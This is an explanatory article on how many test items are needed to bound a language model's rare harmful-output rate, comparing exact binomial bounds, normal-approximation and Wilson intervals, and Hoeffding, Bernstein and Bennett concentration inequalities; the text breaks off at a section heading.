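# How many test items are needed to bound a rare failure rate: concentration bounds, the normal approximation and adaptive red-teaming

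## What does it mean to bound a rare failure rate?

Developers and outside testers evaluate an AI system's safety by giving it prompts or tasks and counting how often it responds harmfully. This count gives a good estimate when failures are common. If a model complies with 80 of 400 dangerous requests, its failure rate is somewhere near 20 percent. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in several thousand will usually get through a few hundred prompts without failing, so a test of that size usually can't distinguish it from a model that never fails. After a test with no failures, the tester can still calculate how high the failure rate could be, and can run enough prompts to bring that upper bound below the rate they are willing to tolerate. Doctors, manufacturers and vehicle engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the mathematics comes from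 them.

For example, a tester may want to show that a language model gives harmful output to fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts from a stated distribution, such as the requests that users send to a customer-service assistant in a month. Each prompt in the evaluation set is an *item*. A *trial* is one scored observation, counted as a single unit in the statistical analysis. In the simplest design, each item produces one trial. The tester draws an item, the model responds once, and a *grader* (a person, a classifier or another model) marks the response as harmful or harmless.

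Published failure rates become hard to interpret when the number of test items differs from the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the model card of Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic ran 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each (1,640 in all), and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the card.

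The *harmful-output rate*, written p, is the probability that the grader marks a trial from the stated distribution as harmful. It depends on the model, the distribution and the grader, so a stricter grader raises p even if the model stays the same. It also depends on which parts of a trial are random. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a single prompt and define the rate over the model's randomly sampled responses to it; in the running example, the prompt is also chosen at random. A bound for one distribution does not carry over to another. Harmful outputs could come from prompts that almost never appear in the test but that real users often send, in which case, as Kaur points out, a perfect test result puts no limit on harm in use.

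The *tolerated rate*, p0, is the rate the evaluation is meant to show the model stays below, here 0.001. The tester computes an *upper bound*, the largest harmful-output rate compatible with the results at the chosen confidence, and passes the model if that bound is no higher than p0. The tester can make two mistakes. *False certification* means passing a model whose true rate is at or above the tolerated rate, and the *error allowance*, delta, caps the probability of this at 5 percent. The tester may also fail a model that is safe enough, and *power* is the probability that such a model passes. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND on testing autonomous vehicles, describes the same two errors. One leads people to believe that a car is safer than human drivers when it is not, and the other delays a technology that could have saved lives.

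The 95 percent figure describes the procedure. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, the upper bound would vary at random, and it would be at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Once the tester has run the items and computed a bound of 0.001, nothing random remains, and the true rate is either below 0.001 or it is not. Saying "there is a 95 percent chance that this model's rate is below 1 in 1,000" requires a prior opinion about the rate, which the methods below do not use.

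### Independent draws and the binomial distribution

The basic calculation assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed. *Independence* means that, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the outcome of another. *Identical distribution* means that every trial is drawn from the same source, so each has the same chance p of ending in harm before the tester knows which prompt will come up. A request for a refund and a request for help with a poison carry very different risks, but if the tester draws every prompt at random from the same pool, each draw has the pool's average risk. A set of near-duplicate prompts breaks independence, and a red-teamer who learns from each attempt can break both assumptions.

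The pool should also be far larger than the sample. The ASTM (2009) standard for this situation distinguishes sampling from an essentially unlimited process, where the binomial distribution applies, from sampling from a finite lot. A tester who cares only about a fixed bank of 5,000 prompts and runs 3,000 of them is sampling from a finite lot, and learns more per item than the binomial formula implies.

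Under the two assumptions, the number of harmful outputs in n trials follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k harmful outputs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n trials fail. Suppose that the model sits exactly at the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 and the tester runs 1,000 items. The formula gives a probability of 36.8 percent for no harmful output, 36.8 percent for one and 18.4 percent for two. So a thousand items, which sounds like the natural size for a rate of one in a thousand, would let a model that is too dangerous through more than a third of the time if the tester passed it on a spotless record.

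The variance of a single score also matters later. If a harmful output scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the average score is p. Since 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average squared score is also p. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the variance is almost p. At a rate of one half the variance is 0.25, about 250 times the 0.000999 at a rate of 0.001. Scores therefore hardly vary when failures are rare, and a method that uses this fact can need far fewer items than one that has to allow for any possible variance.

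### The clean run and the rule of three

A *clean run* is an evaluation in which the grader marks no trial as harmful. Its upper bound takes a few lines to derive.

One trial ends harmlessly with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would be just improbable enough to match the error allowance:

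(1 − p)^n = delta, which gives p = 1 − delta^(1/n).

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(delta). For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to medical readers in 1983, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by Louis. The approximation is good even for small samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for more than 30 patients, and notes that at 20 patients it gives 15 percent, while the exact answer is 14 percent.

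To size an evaluation, the tester runs the same equation the other way: put in the tolerated rate and solve for n.

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) = 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2

This rounds up to 2,995 clean items, which Kaur also reports. The rule of three gives 3,000. A model that fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass such a test 4.996 percent of the time, and a worse model would pass less often, so the chance of false certification stays below 5 percent for every failure rate of p0 or higher.

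Whatever method the tester uses, lowering the tolerated failure rate increases the number of items needed much more than lowering the error allowance does. Cutting the error allowance from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the requirement from 2,995 to 4,603 items, an increase of about half. Cutting the tolerated rate by a factor of ten, to 1 in 10,000, with the allowance still at 5 percent, raises it from 2,995 to 29,956.

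Seeing no failures in too few trials can look much more reassuring than it is. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which Winkler and colleagues also discuss, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the new agent might still be considerably worse.

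Winkler and colleagues use the example to argue against reporting the bound alone. They would start with a prior distribution for the new agent's risk, centred on the old agent's 0.15 percent, and update it on the 167 patients. This gives a 95 percent probability that the risk is below 0.11 percent, whereas the bound is 1.8 percent. They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, while their own estimate of the rate gave 5.3 percent, so the cautious bound had understated the danger to her.

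The second point is right, because an upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. The first is harder to apply to certification. With 167 observations, nearly all the improvement from 1.8 to 0.11 percent comes from the prior, so a regulator who doubts the developer's prior has little reason to accept the result. That regulator can still use the bound without a prior, although it is weaker.

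### When some trials fail

A test that allows no failures often rejects models that meet the requirement. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, completes 2,995 items without a failure 74 percent of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, does so only 22 percent of the time. A tester can raise these odds by running more items and allowing a failure or two, but this requires an upper bound that also covers nonzero failure counts.

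Clopper and Pearson supplied it in 1934. Their *exact binomial bound* extends the clean-run argument: having seen k harmful outputs in n trials, find the rate p at which a result that good or better, meaning k or fewer harmful outputs, would have probability delta. For k = 0 this is the equation above. For k = 1 the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure,

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05,

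and for k = 2 a third term joins the left-hand side, n(n − 1)/2 × p² × (1 − p)^(n − 2). There is no tidy solution for p once k is above zero, but a computer finds it at once. The results for the running example are as follows.

| Harmful outputs | Items needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound if they occur in 2,995 items | Power of the test in the second column if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
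|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.100% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.158% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.210% | 97% |

A single failure in 2,995 items raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 630, although the observed rate is only 1 in 2,995. Each failure that the tester decides to allow requires 1,500 to 1,800 more items but gives a model that should pass a better chance of passing.

The tester has to make that decision in advance. ASTM's guidance on reliability testing has the plan fix both the sample size and the largest number of failures before the test begins. Suppose a tester plans for a clean run of 2,995 items, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,742 items in the hope of passing under the second row. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 can then pass in two ways, which raises the probability of false certification from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

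An "exact" bound is calculated from the binomial distribution itself, not from a normal approximation to it. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, observe that the usual approximate intervals cannot be applied when there are no events. The exact bound also has guaranteed *coverage*, meaning that over repeated evaluations a 95 percent bound contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, but that the guarantee has a drawback. Because failures come in whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95 percent, so the exact method can require more items than an approximate one.

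Many textbooks and programs compute a two-sided interval, with half of the error allowance on each side. Nazeri and colleagues state the Clopper–Pearson equations in that form. A tester who only wants a ceiling can put the whole 5 percent on the upper side. The same clean-run test needs 2,995 items this way and 3,688 with the two-sided formula.

### Three goals that need different sizes

The number of test items needed depends on what the test is meant to establish. Kalra and Paddock calculate how far an autonomous fleet must drive to meet three different goals, using the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers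 takes more than 11 billion miles, if its death rate is truly 20 percent lower and the study is to have 80 percent power.

The same formulas apply to prompts. Bounding the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 items with no failures. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed, so estimating a rate near 1 in 1,000 to within 20 percent takes about 96 failures, which requires about 96,000 items.

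Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as a known number, so their third question, like their first, is mathematically about bounding one system's rate. The third adds a power requirement, which greatly increases the sample size because the true rate is so close to the limit. For example, a model with a true rate of 8 in 10,000 would need roughly 124,000 items for an 80 percent chance of showing that its rate is below 10 in 10,000. They add that the human rate is itself uncertain and changing, and that allowing for this would increase the required mileage further.

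Comparing two AI systems, such as a model before and after safety training, requires test items for both because both failure rates are unknown. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harmful-output rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. Detecting a halving from 1 in 1,000 would take about 37,000 prompts for each. By contrast, 299 prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to bound one model's rate below 1 percent. An evaluation can therefore be large enough to put a useful upper bound on either model's rate but far too small to tell whether the new model is safer than the old one. From here on, the goal is to bound one system's failure rate below one tolerated rate.

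## Why does the normal approximation fail when failures are rare?

Once a trial has failed, the exact binomial bound has no simple formula. A common shortcut treats the observed failure rate as if it followed a bell curve around the true rate. This *normal approximation* relies on the central limit theorem. If n independent trials come from one distribution with mean p and finite variance σ², then the distribution of

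√n × (observed average − p) / σ

gets ever closer to the standard bell curve as n grows. For a yes/no score the variance is p(1 − p), so the observed rate behaves roughly like a draw from a bell curve centred on p with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Statisticians call this standard deviation the *standard error*.

The planning formula follows directly. Let z be the number of standard errors that leaves the accepted probability in the tail of the bell curve: 1.645 for 5 percent in one tail, or 1.96 for 5 percent split between the two. Set the desired margin e equal to z standard errors and solve for n:

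n = z² × p(1 − p) / e².

The normal approximation gives a sample size of 1,068 for a poll with an expected even split and a margin of error of 3 percentage points. With the same margin and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives only five test items, because the margin is thirty times the failure rate. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore argues for setting the margin relative to the rate.

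Even with a sensible margin, the result depends on which p goes into the formula. Suppose a developer believes a model fails 1 time in 10,000 and wants to show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. With p = 0.0001 and a margin of 0.0009 (the gap between the two rates), the formula gives 334 items. That is far too few, because a model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 334 items without a failure 72 percent of the time. With the variance calculated at the tolerated rate, p = 0.001, and a margin of 0.001, the formula gives 2,703 items, which is fairly close to the exact answer of 2,995.

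### The case for the approximation

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argued for using the central limit theorem in AI evaluation. At the time, developers usually reported scores without standard errors and put the highest score in bold. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population and reporting the standard error beside each score. The 95 percent interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

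The method is useful because it needs only the list of scores and works for fractional scores as well as yes/no ones. It also extends to questions that come in related groups and to comparisons of two models on the same questions. Miller derives a sample-size formula for such comparisons. In one worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80 percent power takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

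The normal approximation works very well for the benchmarks that Miller discusses. One of the paper's invented models answers 65.5 percent of 5,000 mathematics questions correctly and so gets about 1,725 wrong. With that many wrong answers, the approximation's probabilities are off by at most 0.7 of a percentage point, by a theorem described below.

Miller's stated conditions are finite variance in the scores and "a large number of questions". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, calls the theorem's conditions "fairly mild". Neither specifies how many questions count as large. Miller's figure of 1,000 is unsuitable as a threshold because it comes from an example in which the two models' scores vary widely from question to question. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand questions produce one failure on average.

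### The Wald interval after a clean run

The standard error depends on the true rate, which the tester doesn't know. Miller's formula uses the observed rate in its place, and the result is the *Wald interval*. Writing p̂ for the observed rate, the one-sided upper bound is

p̂ + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When a test finds no failures, p̂ is zero and so is its standard error. As *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out, the interval then runs from zero to zero, even though a population with a rate above zero can easily produce such a sample. This happens at any sample size, so a tester who relied on the formula would conclude from a single harmless response that the model never fails.

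When a test has no failures, the Wald upper bound is zero, which is below any positive true rate. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 items has no failures 37 percent of the time. The bound therefore covers the true rate at most 63 percent of the time, although its nominal confidence is 95 percent.

The normal approximation still fails with 2,995 items, which is enough for the exact method. A model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate of 0.1 percent will rarely complete that many items without a failure, but a single failure gives a Wald upper bound of 0.088 percent, which is low enough to pass. The model has a 20 percent chance of producing at most one failure, so the chance of false certification is four times the allowed 5 percent.

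Coverage also doesn't improve steadily as the test grows. It is 93.3 percent at 10,000 items but 87.6 percent at 10,100, because failures come in whole numbers. Six failures, a fairly common result, give a bound just above the true rate of 0.1 percent in 10,000 items and just below it in 10,100, so the interval no longer covers the true rate. Thulin, in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the interval's coverage as "particularly erratic" and advises against using the interval in general.

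Bootstrapping has the same weakness. The tester draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between them. If every observed result is zero, every new sample is all zeros too, so the interval again has no width.

### The number of expected failures

The central limit theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, limits the error at any particular n. Take the cumulative distribution of the standardised average, meaning the probability that it falls at or below each value, and compare it with the bell curve's. The largest gap between them is at most

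C × β / √n,

where C is a constant and β is the average cubed distance of a score from its mean, ignoring sign and measured in standard deviations. A lopsided distribution has a large β. For yes/no scores, Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, give it as

β = (p² + (1 − p)²) / √(p(1 − p)).

At a rate of one half this equals 1. At a rate of 0.001 it is about 31.6, because a rare failure lies more than thirty standard deviations from the mean. With the best constant for yes/no scores, 0.4097, and a small p, the limit on the error simplifies to about

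0.41 / √(np).

The number of items now appears only in the product np, the expected number of failures. To guarantee that the normal approximation is off by no more than 5 percentage points, a tester needs 68 items when the failure rate is one half and about 67,000 when it is 1 in 1,000.

The actual error is smaller than the guaranteed bound, but it shrinks at the same slow rate. The last column compares the binomial distribution directly with the normal distribution.

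| Expected failures (np) | Items at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Largest error the theorem allows | Largest actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 41 points | 24 points |
| 3 | 3,000 | 24 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 13 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4.1 points | 2.7 points |

A better theorem could not remove this dependence on np, because the cumulative distribution of a count rises in steps. When np is not too small, the tallest step is about 0.4/√(np) high. A smooth curve must miss the top or bottom of that step by at least half its height, so the error is at least about 0.2/√(np) somewhere.

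*The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) gives 0.4690 as the best value of the constant known to hold for every distribution and every sample size, and 0.4097 as the conjectured value. It proves the conjecture for all samples above a certain size, but that threshold has more than 40 quadrillion digits. For yes/no scores, Schulz proved in 2016 that 0.4097 works at every sample size. When failures are rare, the constant can be somewhat smaller. Zolotukhin and colleagues report 0.3607 for tests of at least 200 trials with between 0.258 and 6 expected failures. The proof uses the Poisson distribution, which approximates counts of rare events much better than the bell curve does. The smaller constant lowers the first guarantee in the table from 41 points to 36.

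These figures describe the worst error at any point of the distribution, but certification depends only on the lower tail, where the normal approximation can be much more accurate. For 2,995 items and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it puts the probability of seeing no failures at 4.2 percent, and the true value is 5.0 percent. That error is too small to explain why the Wald bound has a 20 percent chance of false certification on the same test. Most of the Wald bound's error comes from estimating the variance from only a few failures, or none.

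### The Wilson interval

The *Wilson interval*, also called the score interval, keeps the bell curve but never uses the observed rate to calculate the variance. Edwin Wilson proposed it in 1927. For each candidate rate p, the tester asks whether the observed rate lies within z standard errors of it, using the standard error that would apply if p were the true rate. The upper bound is the largest p that passes, which is the larger solution of

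(p − p̂)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n.

After a clean run p̂ is zero. Dividing both sides by p leaves p = z²(1 − p)/n, and so

p = z² / (n + z²).

This bound is never zero. After 1,000 items with no failures, it is 0.27 percent, compared with an exact bound of 0.30 percent. After one failure in 2,995 items, it is 0.150 percent, which is close to the exact bound of 0.158 percent and well above the Wald bound of 0.088 percent.

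Setting the clean-run bound equal to the tolerated rate gives n = z²(1 − p0)/p0, or 2,703 items for the running example. The planning formula gave the same number when we used the tolerated rate to set both the variance and the margin. The exact method requires about ln(1/delta)/p0 items, so it differs from the normal approximation almost entirely in having ln(1/delta) in place of z².

| Error allowance | z² | ln(1/delta) | Clean items, Wilson | Clean items, exact | Actual chance of false certification with the Wilson size |
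|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2,703 | 2,995 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 5.41 | 4.61 | 5,407 | 4,603 | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 9.55 | 6.91 | 9,540 | 6,905 | 0.007% |

The Wilson bound gives a test size that is about 300 items too small at an allowance of 5 percent, 800 too large at 1 percent, and 2,600 too large at 0.1 percent. The two methods agree at an allowance of about 3.1 percent.

The reversal comes from the shape of the bell curve's tail. The true probability of a clean run falls like e^(−np). On the bell curve, a clean run lies about √(np) standard errors below the expected count, and the probability of a result that low falls roughly like e^(−np/2) multiplied by a slowly shrinking factor. At an allowance of 5 percent, this factor matters more, and the bell curve makes a clean run look less likely than it is. At stricter allowances, the slower exponential matters more, so a clean run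 looks too likely and the tester has to run extra items. As the allowance approaches zero, the Wilson requirement approaches twice the exact one.

The usual way of judging the Wilson interval hides this problem. The common two-sided 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent in the upper tail. That is below the crossing point, so the upper limit is conservative, and bringing it down to 0.1 percent takes 3,838 clean items, compared with 3,688 for the two-sided exact interval. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) finds the same pattern for 97.5 percent upper bounds with 20 trials. Wilson's coverage is slightly too high when the rate is small and well below 97.5 percent when the rate is close to 1. The paper adds that researchers more often plot the coverage of two-sided intervals, which makes the method look better. A tester who relies on those plots and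 then puts the full 5 percent in the upper tail is using the test in the first row of the table, which has a 6.7 percent chance of false certification. The excess over the intended 5 percent is small compared with Wald's, but the test still fails to meet that limit.

### Simulated evaluations

Two recent papers measured coverage by simulating evaluations with known true rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using the central limit theorem (CLT) for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their experiment with independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 in all.

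At 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true rate less often than they should. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated confidence even in the smallest datasets, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. In real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the Wald intervals that Bowyer and colleagues computed had zero width, and others extended below 0 or above 1.

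Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, an open-source statistics package for small AI evaluations. Arawjo simulated twelve fixed pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98 with samples of up to 100 items, running each combination of rate and sample size 2,000 times. In a second comparison, Arawjo drew small random subsets from the results of large existing benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's average as the truth.

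| Method (two-sided 95% interval) | Average coverage, simulated | Worst combination, simulated | Average coverage, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

Wald's average coverage rose from 69 percent at 15 items to 91 percent at 100. Its worst result has the same cause as in the running example, where the interval collapses to zero because no failures are observed. At a failure rate of 2 percent, 15 items produce no failures 74 percent of the time. Arawjo made Wilson the default for yes/no scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar ranking but prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which in its simplest form adds two successes and two failures to the data before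 applying the Wald formula. This prevents the collapse to zero but greatly increases the number of items needed when failures are rare. In the running example, the two added failures raise the requirement to 4,322 clean items.

Neither simulation study deliberately tested true rates near 1 in 1,000. Arawjo's lowest is 2 percent, twenty times the tolerated rate. Bowyer and colleagues drew rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so each draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below 0.001, and a set of 100 draws has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one rate that low. Their further checks used distributions centred near 17, 50 and 83 percent, and fixed rates of 50, 80 and 95 percent.

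The results still carry over in part, because the error depends mainly on the expected number of failures. At a failure rate of 2 percent, 15 to 100 items produce 0.3 to 2 expected failures, the same as 300 to 2,000 items at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Arawjo's results at the lowest rates are therefore a reasonable guide to a rare-failure test of that size. The 92.5 percent figure from Bowyer and colleagues is a much poorer guide, because it averages over rates that mostly produce dozens of both failures and successes in 100 questions.

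The same reasoning limits Bowyer and colleagues' statement that methods based on the central limit theorem work well with thousands of examples. That holds for ordinary benchmark scores, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the Wald bound from 2,995 items has 80 percent coverage. They decline to name a sample size above which the theorem is safe to use because it depends on the context, and the result for rare failures is consistent with that. Their Bayesian alternative works well for rare failures. With a uniform prior and no observed failures, its one-sided 95 percent bound reaches 0.1 percent after 2,994 items, one fewer than the exact method needs.

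## What does Bennett's inequality guarantee, and how does it give a sample size?

A *concentration inequality* limits the probability that an average differs from its expected value by at least a given amount. Unlike the normal approximation, it holds at every sample size. The exact binomial bound does too, but it applies only to yes/no scores with a common failure rate. Concentration inequalities also cover fractional scores and items with different failure rates, and several extend to dependent trials. However, they can require more items than an exact calculation.

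The number of test items a concentration bound requires depends on the information it uses. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores. Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities also use the variance, which is small when failures are rare.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Take n independent scores between 0 and 1. Call their observed average X̄ and its expected value p. Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits the probability that the observed average falls short by t or more:

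Pr(p − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The same limit applies to an average that is too high by t. Jebara (2018), in *A refinement of Bennett's inequality with applications to portfolio optimization*, states the general version, which requires independent scores but allows each to have its own distribution, with its own range and mean. The exponent is then −2n²t² divided by the sum of the squared ranges.

Setting the right-hand side equal to the error allowance gives a sample size:

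n = ln(1/delta) / (2t²).

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a test finds no failures, the observed rate is t = 0.001 below the true rate. For that t, the formula gives a sample size of about 1.5 million items, but the exact number needed is 2,995.

This excess arises because Hoeffding's proof allows for the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. That variance is 0.25, about 250 times the true variance at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. In *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, Maurer and Pontil (2009) criticize the use of Hoeffding's inequality in machine learning for the same reason, because its margin of error shrinks like 1/√n however little the scores vary. Bennett's margin shrinks like 1/n if the variance is zero.

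### Deriving Bennett's inequality

George Bennett published his inequality in 1962. *On the Bennett-Hoeffding inequality* (Pinelis, 2009) quotes his reason for wanting such a result, which was that most practical problems require information about sums of a few variables, or of variables with different distributions. A theorem about what happens as the number of variables grows without limit is little help with such sums.

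Let Y be the deviation of one score from its expected value, measured in the direction that worries the tester. If the worry is too many failures, Y is the score minus its mean. If the worry is too few, Y is the mean minus the score. Bennett's inequality needs three things:

- The deviations are independent.
- No deviation exceeds a known cap, b. There is no limit on how far a deviation can go in the other direction.
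- The average variance of the deviations is s², or at most s².

It then guarantees that

Pr(average of Y ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(n s²/b²) × h(bt/s²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: the probability that it reaches a is at most its mean divided by a. The tester applies this to an exponential of the sum. For any positive number λ, the average deviation reaches t exactly when e^(λ × sum of Y) reaches e^(λnt), so

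Pr(average of Y ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) × E[e^(λ × sum of Y)].

Here E denotes the expected value. Because the deviations are independent, the expected value of the exponential of the sum is the product of the expected values E[e^(λY)], one for each item. These are the *moment generating functions* of the deviations. Only this step uses independence.

Next comes a limit on each moment generating function that uses only the cap and the variance. The ratio (e^y − 1 − y)/y² rises as y rises. Since Y is never above b, this gives

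e^(λY) ≤ 1 + λY + Y² × (e^(λb) − 1 − λb)/b².

Taking expected values removes the middle term, because Y averages zero, and turns Y² into the variance. Since 1 + x is never more than e^x,

E[e^(λY)] ≤ exp((s²/b²) × (e^(λb) − 1 − λb)).

Multiplying the limits for all n items adds their exponents. The variances therefore enter only through their average, which is why items may have different distributions. The probability is now at most

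exp(−n × [λt − (s²/b²)(e^(λb) − 1 − λb)]).

This bound holds for every positive λ, so the tester can choose the λ that makes the bound smallest. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives λ = (1/b) × ln(1 + bt/s²), and substituting that value gives Bennett's formula.

Wellner (2018) gives a very similar derivation in *The Cramér - Chernoff method*, and *Theory Bennett_Inequality* contains a computer-checked proof. Jebara notes that Bennett gave two proofs, one that requires a limit on the deviations in both directions and one that requires only the cap. Jebara's refinement skips the step that replaces 1 + x by e^x, which makes the inequality strictly tighter. When failures are rare, x is so small that this step barely loosens the bound. At a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, the refinement reduces the required sample by one or two items out of several thousand.

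### The Poisson distribution and Bernstein's inequality

Bennett's limit on the moment generating function of the whole sum has the same form as the moment generating function of a centred Poisson count. A Poisson distribution describes the number of rare, independent events in a period when the expected number is known. If that expected number is ν, the moment generating function of the count minus ν is exp(ν(e^λ − 1 − λ)). Bennett's limit uses ν = ns²/b² and jumps of size b instead of size 1. Pinelis points out that no smaller limit is possible if the tester knows only the total variance and the cap, because a Poisson sum of jumps of size b is the worst case.

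This suits rare failures well. With a cap of 1 and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ns²/b² is almost exactly np, the expected number of failures, and the number of failures in a large test closely follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. Bennett's inequality is then almost the same as the best exponential bound on the probability of seeing too many failures.

Bernstein's inequality, which is older, replaces h with a simpler function. For every u ≥ 0,

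h(u) ≥ u² / (2 + 2u/3).

Putting the right-hand side into Bennett's formula gives

Pr(average of Y ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2(s² + bt/3))).

The assumptions are the same and the result is slightly weaker, but the role of each term is easy to see. When the deviation t is small compared with s²/b, the variance dominates and the formula behaves like the tail of a bell curve with variance s². When t is large, the bt/3 term dominates and the exponent grows only in proportion to t, because a few large jumps can produce a large deviation.

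### From the inequality to a sample size

Setting Bennett's limit equal to the error allowance and solving for n gives

n = b² × ln(1/delta) / (s² × h(bt/s²)).

For the running example with a cap of 1, the variance at the tolerated rate is 0.000999 and the deviation is 0.001. Then bt/s² is 1.001, h is 0.387 and n is 7,749. Bernstein's version can be solved without computing h:

n = 2(s² + bt/3) × ln(1/delta) / t².

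The requirement grows far more slowly than Hoeffding's as the tolerated rate falls. Write the margin as a fixed fraction of the tolerated rate, t = c × p0, where c = 1 means that the test allows no failures. Since s² is almost p0, the ratio bt/s² is almost c when b = 1, whatever the tolerated rate. Bennett's formula becomes

n ≈ ln(1/delta) / (p0 × h(c)),

while Hoeffding's is

n = ln(1/delta) / (2c² × p0²).

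Making the tolerated rate ten times smaller therefore multiplies Bennett's requirement by ten and Hoeffding's by a hundred. The standard error explains the difference. The true standard error of an observed rate is about √(p0/n), and keeping it at a fixed fraction of p0 requires a fixed number of expected failures, n × p0. Hoeffding's inequality in effect uses a standard error of 1/(2√n), which doesn't shrink as failures become rarer, so n must grow as 1/p0² to keep it at a fixed fraction of p0.

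Bennett's inequality has this advantage only because the variance falls along with the tolerated rate. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, apply it with a fixed variance. Their coding agent keeps a bank of written lessons from earlier tasks, and they compare success rates with different versions of the bank on held-out tasks. They set the variance of the per-task difference at 0.025 and calculate how many tasks they need to certify how far performance has fallen from its peak. With eight versions of the bank, an allowance of 10 percentage points for sampling error requires 51 tasks, 5 points requires 157 and 2 points requires 787. Reducing the allowance fivefold therefore multiplies the number of tasks by about 15, and at still smaller allowances the number grows almost in proportion to the inverse square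 of the allowance.

### Too few failures

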